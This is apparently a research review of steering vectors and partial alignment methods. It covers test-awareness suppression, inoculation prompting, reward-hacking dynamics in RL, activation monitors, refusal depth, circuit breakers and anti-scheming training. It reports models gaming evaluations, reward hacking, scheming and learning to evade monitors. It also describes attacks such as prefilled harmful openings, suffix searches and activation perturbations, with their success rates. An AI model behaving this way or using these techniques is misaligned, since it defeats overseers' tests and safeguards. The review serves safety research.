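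The answers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, which general disturbance from the injection could not have produced. With the document, this information rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfectly identifying nine equally common concepts would take about 3.2 bits.

In these studies the researchers asked the model about injections, and the Qwen model's results depended almost entirely on how they asked. Noticing a vector also doesn't mean resisting it. Still, together with the restarts, these results mean that developers can't assume a steered model has no information about the steering. This matters most when the steering is meant to hide something from the model.

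### Steering against test awareness

Models often recognise safety tests, and if they behave better when they recognise one, the results make them look safer than they are. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. One way developers can try to hide a test from a model is to find a direction in its activations that separates tests from ordinary use, steer the model away from the test side, and run the tests again.

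Anthropic suppressed vectors for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while running automated audits of its behaviour, tests of agentic misalignment, deception and sycophancy, and questions on biology. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one vector, called "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits and made the model mention being tested less often. Other vectors for test awareness, and random vectors used as controls, had much smaller effects.

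The comparison with random controls is good evidence that the increase wasn't just damage from steering. The size of the increase is harder to judge. Anthropic reported that the steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, those three models were unsteered, so awareness of being tested may have lowered their rates of misbehaviour.

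The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and other tests changed little. Anthropic offers two interpretations in its conclusion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. In that case, the vector weakened a working defence, much as compliance vectors weaken refusal, and the steered results exaggerate the danger. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to steer the model with the same vector on real misuse attempts that it had refused without suspecting a test. If it then began to comply, the vector would be doing more than removing test awareness.

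### Whether the awareness is gone

A steered test also shows little if the model still recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's steering reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness, at least on some measures. Spoken and unspoken awareness can move in opposite directions. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted in 11.0 per cent of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3 per cent.

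Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), who cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model whose unspoken awareness of being tested leaves a visible trace. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. They then steered the model towards deployment by editing six layers, and compared this with adding a sentence to the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

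| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The vector nearly eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but the sign remained in most answers where the model was almost certain it was being tested. The vector lowered the log-odds of the sign by similar amounts on MMLU (about 3.5) and HarmBench (about 3.3), although the shift varied widely on other sets. A fixed shift is least likely to be enough on tests that the model finds obvious, which is where a developer most needs the steering to work.

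Telling the model that it was not being tested worked far better than the steering vector. This may not work as well on other models, because a model more likely to suspect a test could treat an unprompted denial as evidence of one.

Developers could make up for incomplete steering if they could tell which prompts the model still recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for reading this from activations. They built the methods on the original model, so that the methods had no information about the sign. They scored each method by how often it ranked a prompt that drew the sign above one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. The best linear probe reached a median of 0.66 over four sets of prompts, and the best method of any kind reached 0.72. The direction that worked best for steering scored only 0.49 as a probe at the same position, no better than guessing. Conversely,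 in *Ghost Hunt*, a direction meant for detection was useless for steering.

The experiment used one artificial model, and its sign mostly depends on whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The original Qwen model often commented on the suspicious intent behind safety tests, but the trained model's sign did not follow those comments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the kind of recognition that matters most in a safety test. It also measured only the sign, not whether steering changed how safely the model behaved.

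### From a steered test to ordinary use

Results on behaviour vary between models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B against test awareness left its self-preservation rate nearly unchanged, while steering towards awareness cut the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. The paper interprets the first result as a sign that the model had not been hiding self-preservation from the test. But only 0.8 per cent of the unsteered answers contained keywords about being tested, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The second result shows that awareness, or at least this vector, can make the model look considerably safer.

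An increase in misbehaviour under steering is thus more informative than no change. An increase well above what random vectors cause gives developers a reason to distrust the original score, though it does not show how often the model misbehaves in use. If nothing changes, the model may behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it, or it may still have recognised the test. It may even have detected the steering. If a developer steers a model only during tests, the presence of a vector is evidence of a test, and a model able to detect injected concepts could in principle use that evidence.

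The direction from "test" to "not a test" may also be the wrong one to steer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable production work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model on its best behaviour would do better. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective substantially raised its success rate if the stated objective was correct and lowered it if the objective was wrong. The study used prompts and no steering. If the result holds more widely, a steering vector could remove a model's idea that it is being tested without changing its guess about what it is expected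 to do.

A quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. But the line also reveals what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked by hinting at the objective. Peralice calls the findings very tentative.

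Test awareness is more common in the newest models, so its effect on behaviour matters more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state connected test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Steering could supply part of that estimate if Anthropic also reported random controls and how much awareness remained.

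Developers can also make the test harder for the model to recognise, without steering its activations. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, so the prompts look like ordinary use. This method suits average-case evaluation well, but it covers only situations that users have already brought to an earlier model.

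## Steering and further training

The results of even a realistic safety test apply only to the weights tested, and developers usually change those weights soon afterwards. They fine-tune the model on new examples and also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

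Training puts a different kind of pressure on a safeguard than input search does, because training changes the model's weights. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past a steering vector, the model stays the same, and the next person who asks an ordinary question is no more likely to get a bad answer. But if the model gives a bad answer even occasionally during training and the grader rewards it, the weights change, and similar answers become more likely on later attempts and perhaps on other tasks.

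A developer can steer during training, to influence what the weights learn, or afterwards, to correct for what they have learned.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations that are useful but full of flattery. To limit how much flattery the model learns, the company can use preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The company makes a difference-of-means vector for flattery, adds it throughout training so that the model flatters more, and removes it before release. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector in place, the model doesn't need to shift towards flattery to fit the data, so training puts less pressure on the weights to learn the trait.

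A simple sum shows the logic. Say that the data call for 4 units of flattery along the vector's direction, that the model starts with none, and that training adjusts the weights until

units from the weights + units from the vector = 4

| Vector during training | Units the weights learn | Flattery after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| +3, towards flattery | 1 | 1 |
| −3, away from flattery | 7 | 7 |

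Steering away from flattery would backfire here, because the weights would learn 7 units to overcome the vector and keep them after it was removed. Real training is messier than this example, because a model can also learn to flatter in ways the vector doesn't capture, and the vector gives no protection against those.

The released model runs without a vector, so it avoids the damage that steering does to written answers. But the developer has to know which trait to supply before training starts.

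In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) independently tested preventative steering in nine setups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families. The training data in each setup combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Narrow training of this kind can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without making it misaligned.

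The researchers compared preventative steering, with the vector added at a strength of 5, to three other existing methods. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in words, the second method deletes the trait's directions from the activations during training, and the third penalises the model for changing its answers to neutral prompts. Averaged over the nine setups, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one.

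The researchers' own method did somewhat better. They first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it, frozen, while the model learns the task, then remove it. One version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and results varied greatly between setups. The steering vector might also have done better with its strength tuned to each setup.

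Preventative steering has an advantage when no instruction can bring out the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues built three such cases: a cipher the model could not yet write, hate speech it refused to produce, and a sycophantic style in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Preventative steering performed well in two of three, while inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. The adapters worked in all three.

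### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out at deployment.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on coding problems whose example solutions all cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions even from the cheating solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much less well. The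 method also reduced sycophancy about mathematics, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), showed in *Inoculation Prompting* how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English, still often in capitals. They then tested datasets of insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes in art, all of which cause emergent misalignment. Adding one sentence to the training prompts, calling the model a malicious, evil assistant, substantially lowered the misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

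Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning minimises −log P(answer | prompt). For a one-token answer, each step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − P. If the model gives the cheating answer a 1 per cent chance, the push is 0.99. An instruction to cheat that raises the chance to 50 per cent reduces the push to 0.5. The model then has less to learn, and part of what it learns depends on the instruction.

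Wichers and colleagues found that in four of five cases, the prompts that brought out the most bad behaviour before training tended to protect best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the Qwen 2 base model, none of the prompts brought out any reward hacking, yet they still reduced it after training, so surprise is probably not the whole explanation. The method can also be sensitive to wording. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

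Both groups ran their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, where the dataset fixes the answers. The main evidence from reinforcement learning (RL) is a 2025 result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Riché and colleagues cite. In production RL, inoculation prompting led to a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in the emergent misalignment that reward hacking causes. This figure covers the wider misalignment, not the hacking itself.

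Some inputs can still bring out the trait after inoculation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues could make their inoculated models broadly misaligned with various system prompts, including one, not used in training, that told the model it wrote insecure code. Riché and colleagues found that prompts which contradict the inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share its keywords can also bring the behaviour back. The method may therefore turn a model that misbehaves fairly often into one more like Spiked, whose failures are concentrated on particular inputs. Someone who guessed the inoculation prompt would have a good idea which inputs to try.

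Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection from inoculation weakens with longer training. Two of their six models also became more willing to follow requests for bad behaviour after inoculation. Preventative steering might leave a similar weakness. A user can't type a steering vector into a prompt, but Bigelow and colleagues found that prompts and vectors can push a model in the same direction.

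### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

A fixed dataset contains the same number of bad examples throughout training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own examples, so a trait that earns reward becomes more common and is then rewarded more often. Steering or safety training before RL can make a trait rare at the start, which might prevent it from spreading or might only delay its spread.

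In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They call it Trait Selection Decomposition and have tested it on several RL pipelines. A simpler model, from the research group Geodesic, is enough to work through the question of prevention or delay. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the model chooses between a few behaviours. Each behaviour i has a score, and a higher score makes the behaviour more likely. On average, a training step changes the score in proportion to

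pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the behaviour's current probability, rᵢ its average reward and r̄ the model's average reward over everything it does. A behaviour therefore gains if it earns more than average, and it gains faster if the model already does it often.

In one of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn 0.8 on average, while hacks always succeed and earn 1. If the model does nothing else and hacks with probability p, then r̄ = 0.8 + 0.2p. The score for hacking rises by 0.2p(1 − p) per unit of training, and the score for honesty falls by the same amount. The log-odds of hacking therefore rise at a rate of

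0.4 × p × (1 − p)

This rate is positive whenever p lies between 0 and 1, so in this model hacking always becomes dominant eventually, but the rate is tiny when p is tiny. The middle column of the table gives the training time, in arbitrary units, before half of all attempts are hacks. The last column gives the time under a different rule, common in models of natural selection, in which the log-odds rise at a constant rate equal to the difference in reward, 0.2.

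| Starting rate of hacking | Time to 50%, Geodesic's rule | Time to 50%, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,530 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 46 |

Under Geodesic's rule, making a rare hack ten times rarer increases the training needed before it takes over nearly tenfold. Under the other rule, it adds about 12 units of training, however rare the hack already is. Under both rules the hack is delayed rather than prevented, but the first delay could outlast any realistic training run, while the second might be trivial. Geodesic lists the dependence on its update rule as an open question, and neither rule has been shown by measurement to describe a language model.

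Real training also samples a limited number of attempts, and the grader can't reward a hack that the model never tries. At a starting rate of 0.01 per cent, 1,000 attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of including a hack, whereas 100,000 attempts would include about ten. A partial method can therefore prevent a trait from spreading if it makes the trait too rare to appear during the run. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs sampled the hack early by chance and the model learned it, even at starting rates where the averaged equations predicted honest behaviour over the same amount of training.

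The starting rate matters most when two traits earn exactly the same reward. The reward then doesn't favour either trait, and on average the one that starts out more common comes to dominate. For example, a model might complete a coding task because it aims to help the user or because it aims for a high score, and identical code earns the same reward either way. Geodesic simulated this case and found that runs with different starting mixtures of motives looked the same throughout training but behaved differently in new situations. If steering or safety training makes the better motive the more common one before RL begins, the benefit could last.

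Varied training may break the tie, however. *Physics of RL* presents another toy model, in which reasoning about what the grader will reward competes with skills specific to each task. An AI that learns to reason about the grader on one task can do so on others, whereas a task-specific skill may be useless elsewhere. Even if a developer makes this reward-seeking rarer at the start, it still comes to dominate in the toy model if training is varied enough. The amount of variety required follows roughly a power law in the starting rate. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills, and the author warns against taking the details seriously. But Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

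*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence from a production model. It examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of an RL run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is what we would expect if RL strengthens reward-seeking, though a single run can't show which features of the training caused the shift.

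### A monitor built before the update

A developer may build a steering vector or monitor before further training and use it afterwards. The tool is useful only if the updated model's activations still have roughly the same meaning. In one encouraging result, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts from a base model and again from two versions trained with RL, one of which could cheat on its coding tests. The cosine similarity between old and new directions was at least 0.99 in every case. Thresholds may still need recalibrating, though, and the direction may affect behaviour more or less than it did before.

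Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a complete monitor in this way in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. Their base model, gpt-oss-20b, almost never hacked its coding tests. The updated version had gone through 360 steps of RL in an environment with known flaws. For instance, a program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer. The instructions described these flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but the updated model often did.

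The researchers trained the monitor without using the updated model. They had another language model write examples of reasoning that adopted an exploit, considered and rejected one, or never mentioned one. They then ran the base model on these examples and trained the monitor on its activations. After each token, the monitor compresses the activations so far into a short summary and uses it to compute a hacking score between 0 and 1. On 553 answers from the updated model, it caught every answer labelled as a hack and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those, a language model judge found reasoning related to an exploit.

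At each token where the score exceeds 0.5, the software shifts the activation in the direction that lowers the score, so this is another gated method. The researchers tried it on 64 coding problems, with one answer per problem at each strength. Without steering, the updated model hacked 24 of them (37.5 per cent) and passed the tests honestly on 12. At the best strength, detected hacks fell to zero, and the model kept all 12 honest passes and added two. However, more answers ended without code, so some former hacks became failures to answer.

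This is a striking result for a monitor built before the update, but the test is very small. Zero hacks in 64 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, and keeping 12 passes out of 12 is compatible with losing up to about a fifth of them. The researchers also chose the strength using the same 64 problems. Their main count relies on rules that detect known exploits in the final answer, although they also had a language model check for cases the rules missed. The monitor's training examples depicted exploits of flaws already known to the researchers, so the experiment provides little evidence about kinds of hack that nobody anticipated. The monitor also played no part in the RL, so that training put no pressure on it.

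In a second experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the RL from the base model, this time using the frozen monitor to help set the reward. They penalised flagged tokens and withheld the reward for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs for 720 steps, twice the original length. On held-out problems, the models also produced more honest passes than models trained without the monitor. A plain linear probe worked about as well, so the result doesn't depend on the more elaborate design. With a difference-of-means monitor, however, the reward collapsed and the researchers stopped training early.

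Training against a monitor of a model's internal states can teach the model to evade the monitor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw this when they used the monitor's score as a direct penalty, which lets the training algorithm calculate how to change the weights to lower the score. After 720 steps, they ran known hacks through the trained models, and the original monitor no longer flagged them. When they used the score only to adjust the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all of the same hacks. In that setup, the algorithm gets information about which tokens lower the reward, but no direct information about how to change the activations that the monitor reads. Whether the monitor would still work after much longer training is unknown.

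### Reinforcement learning with a vector in place

None of these experiments used RL to train a model's weights while applying a fixed steering vector. Riché and colleagues applied a vector during training, but the training was supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues used RL, but with an instruction instead of a vector. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered a model after RL, and in their training experiments the monitor changed the reward or the training objective and did not steer. Meek and colleagues trained a vector against reward hacking, but they froze the model's weights. There seems to be no published experiment that combines RL on the weights with a fixed vector, so what follows is inference.

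A vector that supplies the unwanted trait could be risky in RL because the model writes its own training examples. With a reward-hacking vector, the model would attempt more hacks and the grader would reward them. Because the vector would account for some of the hacking, each hack would change the weights less, but there would be many more hacks. Riché and colleagues report the same concern about inoculation prompts, which can shift a model's exploration during RL towards unwanted strategies.

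A vector that pushes away from hacking would at first make hacks rarer and delay their spread. But if the model still hacked occasionally and earned more reward by doing so than by honest work, training would reinforce any weight change that offset the vector. Since a fixed vector acts like one more constant in the network, training could in principle cancel it by learning the opposite constant. The developer might see little change while the vector was on, but after switching it off might find that the model hacked more than if it had been trained without the vector, as in the last row of the flattery example.

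A fairly small experiment could check whether the weights learn to compensate for the steering vector. Researchers would run the same RL with the vector, with a random vector of the same length, and with no vector, and test each model at intervals with its vector on and off. If reward hacking with the vector off rose faster in the first run than in the other two, the weights would be learning to compensate.

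## Other partial alignment methods under the same tests

Most alignment methods change a model's weights, so there is no vector to switch off. They can still be partial, because training may teach a model to hide an ability, or to avoid a behaviour in familiar situations, without removing either. The tests that expose the limits of steering can also expose these failures.

### Refusal training and the first few tokens

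In refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a model on refusals of harmful requests or rewards refusals through reinforcement learning. This makes the model much less likely to comply with harmful requests that are stated plainly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base and chat versions of two 7-billion-parameter models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, and the chat version to none. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4 and 2.1 per cent.

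The researchers then wrote the first words of a refusal into the base models' replies and let the models continue from there, which takes far less compute than training. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1 per cent for Llama and 1.0 per cent for Gemma, nearly as large a reduction as training produced.

The chat models seem to rely on the same shortcut. Llama's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 per cent of the instructions. Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions' next-token probabilities at each position in ready-made harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat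 model went on to give one in 42.1 per cent of cases, and in 57.0 per cent when they supplied 40.

The concentration on early tokens probably arises because fine-tuning has little effect on tokens that the model already expects, as with inoculation prompting. The opening word of a refusal may be unlikely at first, so training raises its probability a lot, but a model that has just written "I apologize, but I cannot" needs hardly any training to finish the sentence. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the later words of a refusal carry little information to learn from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that is concentrated at the start and then decays. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces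 a half-finished harmful answer for the grader to penalise.

The weakness also makes refusal training easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

### Making refusals go deeper

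If the problem is that training data never includes refusals partway through a harmful answer, developers can add them. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples, many of which start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The table gives attack success rates for the Llama chat model before and after this training.

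| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search for a suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The extra training lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Proportionally, it helped least against the suffix search, which looks for a string of characters to add to the request that will make the model open its reply with agreement. That search targets the old model's weakness, and one designed for the new model might succeed more than 18 or 19 per cent of the time.

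Several later methods also try to extend refusal beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model in stages. This roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with a standard method, and the effect was still strong 20 to 100 tokens into the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, which moves most of the effect of training from the opening words to the assessment. This removes one obvious target for attackers but presumably makes the assessment a new one.

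The model may not need to learn anything new about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. The activations at this marker clearly separated harmful from harmless replies, and did so more clearly as the reply got longer. Activations at ordinary tokens were much less informative. So a model can contain a strong signal that its answer is harmful and still continue writing it.

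The evidence that safety training affects only the first few words of a reply comes from selected models and settings, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show that all safety training works this way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because harmful text later in a reply can lead the model away from safe behaviour in the same way.

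### Refusal under internal perturbation

An attacker who controls the model's software can disturb its activations without changing the text. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusal training withstands this. They gave models 100 harmful requests and added a random vector to the activations at one layer as the model answered. They repeated this for every layer of 12 open models.

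Across five chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding the vector at each model's most vulnerable layer raised the share of unsafe answers from 6–18 per cent to 23–47 per cent. The peak rate depended on the vector's direction. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three random draws gave peak rates of 42, 56 and 65 per cent. When the researchers used this model's gradients to choose a direction that favoured a harmful answer, its peak rate rose from 41 to 82 per cent.

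Gu and colleagues also report that the attack works on at least one layer for 52 to 94 per cent of requests, but these figures are less reliable. The model that judged the answers agreed with human labels only 79 per cent of the time, and taking the best of 32 layers gives 32 chances for a false success. A judge that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe answers, independently at each layer, would produce at least one false success for 81 per cent of requests.

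These perturbations are larger than the paper's word "minor" suggests. The paper's formula gives each added vector the same mean and spread as the activation it is added to, and therefore the same length. A random vector of that length turns the activation by roughly 45 degrees. The experiment shows that refusal often fails under a disturbance that leaves the model able to write a relevant answer, but it doesn't show that a small disturbance would be enough.

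To repair the weakness, the researchers collected 4,862 cases in which a vector had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They trained the models on 60 per cent of these, adding a random vector at the vulnerable layer and teaching each model to still give its original safe answer. They then blended the trained weights with the original ones to limit the damage to general ability. The results below are for the three chat models on the remaining cases.

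| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trained weights in the blend | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Attack success at the worst layer, before | 60% | 36% | 35% |
| Attack success at the worst layer, after | 28% | 13% | 30% |
| Mathematics score, before and after | 76%, 75% | 91%, 87% | 82%, 79% |
| Common-sense score, before and after | 72%, 68% | 84%, 84% | 78%, 78% |

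Training cut the rate by more than half in two models. It did little for Llama 3.1, perhaps because the blend kept only a tenth of the trained weights. The protection spread to layers not used in training, but the most vulnerable layer moved (from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen), which Gu and colleagues compare to a game of "whack-a-mole". Both training and testing used random vectors, not the gradient-guided ones that had worked twice as well on Llama 3.1.

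### Circuit breakers

Refusal training works on what the model writes. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that works on the activations behind the writing. The developer trains a copy of the model on two kinds of text. On harmful replies, training lowers

Σ max(0, cos(r, r₀))

and on ordinary replies and refusals it lowers

Σ ‖r − r₀‖²

Here r₀ is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, r is the trained copy's activation at the same place, and the sums run over the chosen layers. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction (cosine 0), and keeps the activations for everything else where they were. The later layers should then be unable to continue the harmful answer.

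Circuit breaking doesn't depend on how a reply starts, which should make it more robust than ordinary refusal. In the 2024 experiments, the activations did move away from the original ones when researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. The paper claimed high robustness, even against attacks that directly alter the vectors a model converts its input into. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) and the study of 12 defences were among the later re-evaluations that used attacks designed for the defence, which reached success rates of up to 100 per cent.

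*Training with Honeypots* (2026) identifies a possible reason for such failures. The training objective rewards changing the activations rather than lowering the probability of harmful text. A model can therefore hack this reward by representing harmful content in some new way while remaining quite likely to write it. The paper's own variant trains the model so that, when the defence fails, its answers tend to be less useful to an attacker. This is a sensible aim for a partial method, because it limits what attackers gain if some attacks will always succeed.

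Measurements disagree on whether circuit breakers make a model worse at conversation. The developers' released version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, while the undefended model scored 6.44. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes another way of pushing activations apart to stop attacks from transferring between models, retrained circuit breakers from the official recipe and found a loss of 0.18 points. The source of the difference is unknown, but the retrained figure is the safer estimate because it would be surprising for a safety method to improve conversation.

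### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. At each step, a search looks for the small change δ to the activations that does most to make the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights to behave well in spite of it:

minimise over weights [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(safe answer, given h + δ) ]

In this formula, h is the activation and ε limits how far the search can move it. The repair by Gu and colleagues is similar but needs less computation, because it uses random vectors instead of a search. Working inside the model spares developers from guessing which wordings an attacker will use. Casper and colleagues proposed the search-based method in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported the same year that it made models more robust to persistent harmful behaviour.

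Because of the inner maximum, this is the only method here that trains directly against a worst case. But the training covers only pushes up to length ε at the layers the developer chose, and the search may miss the most damaging of these. An attack written in words may also push the activations further, or push them at other layers. Gu and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly judged such training by the models' outputs and have seldom measured how robust the activations became.

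Searching for attacks at every training step takes a lot of compute. Recent work has tried to reduce that compute or widen the range of attacks. MixAT (2025) combines changes to the model's internal vectors with text attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a small edit to the activations instead of all the weights, and runs the search on a copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. The method works best when the edit covers a stretch of tokens at the end of the text and avoids the last layers. The experiments used classifiers, which only have to output a label, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a model that writes long answers.

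### Training against scheming with a written specification

The methods so far try to stop a model from doing what a malicious user asks. But a model can also scheme, pretending to be aligned while pursuing some other aim, without any malicious user. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt, with Apollo Research, to train scheming out of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

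They used deliberative alignment, which, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), starts from the observation that reasoning models respond more safely when given a written policy. Putting a long policy in every prompt is slow, and a model may overlook the part that matters, so developers train the model to identify the relevant policy and reason from it. Here the policy forbids covert actions and strategic deception, tells the model to report violations, and requires it to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. It also rules out exceptions for unfamiliar situations. A written specification in the prompt had worked well against reward hacking, but a single added sentence undid most of the benefit. Training a model on such a specification might make the benefit harder to undo.

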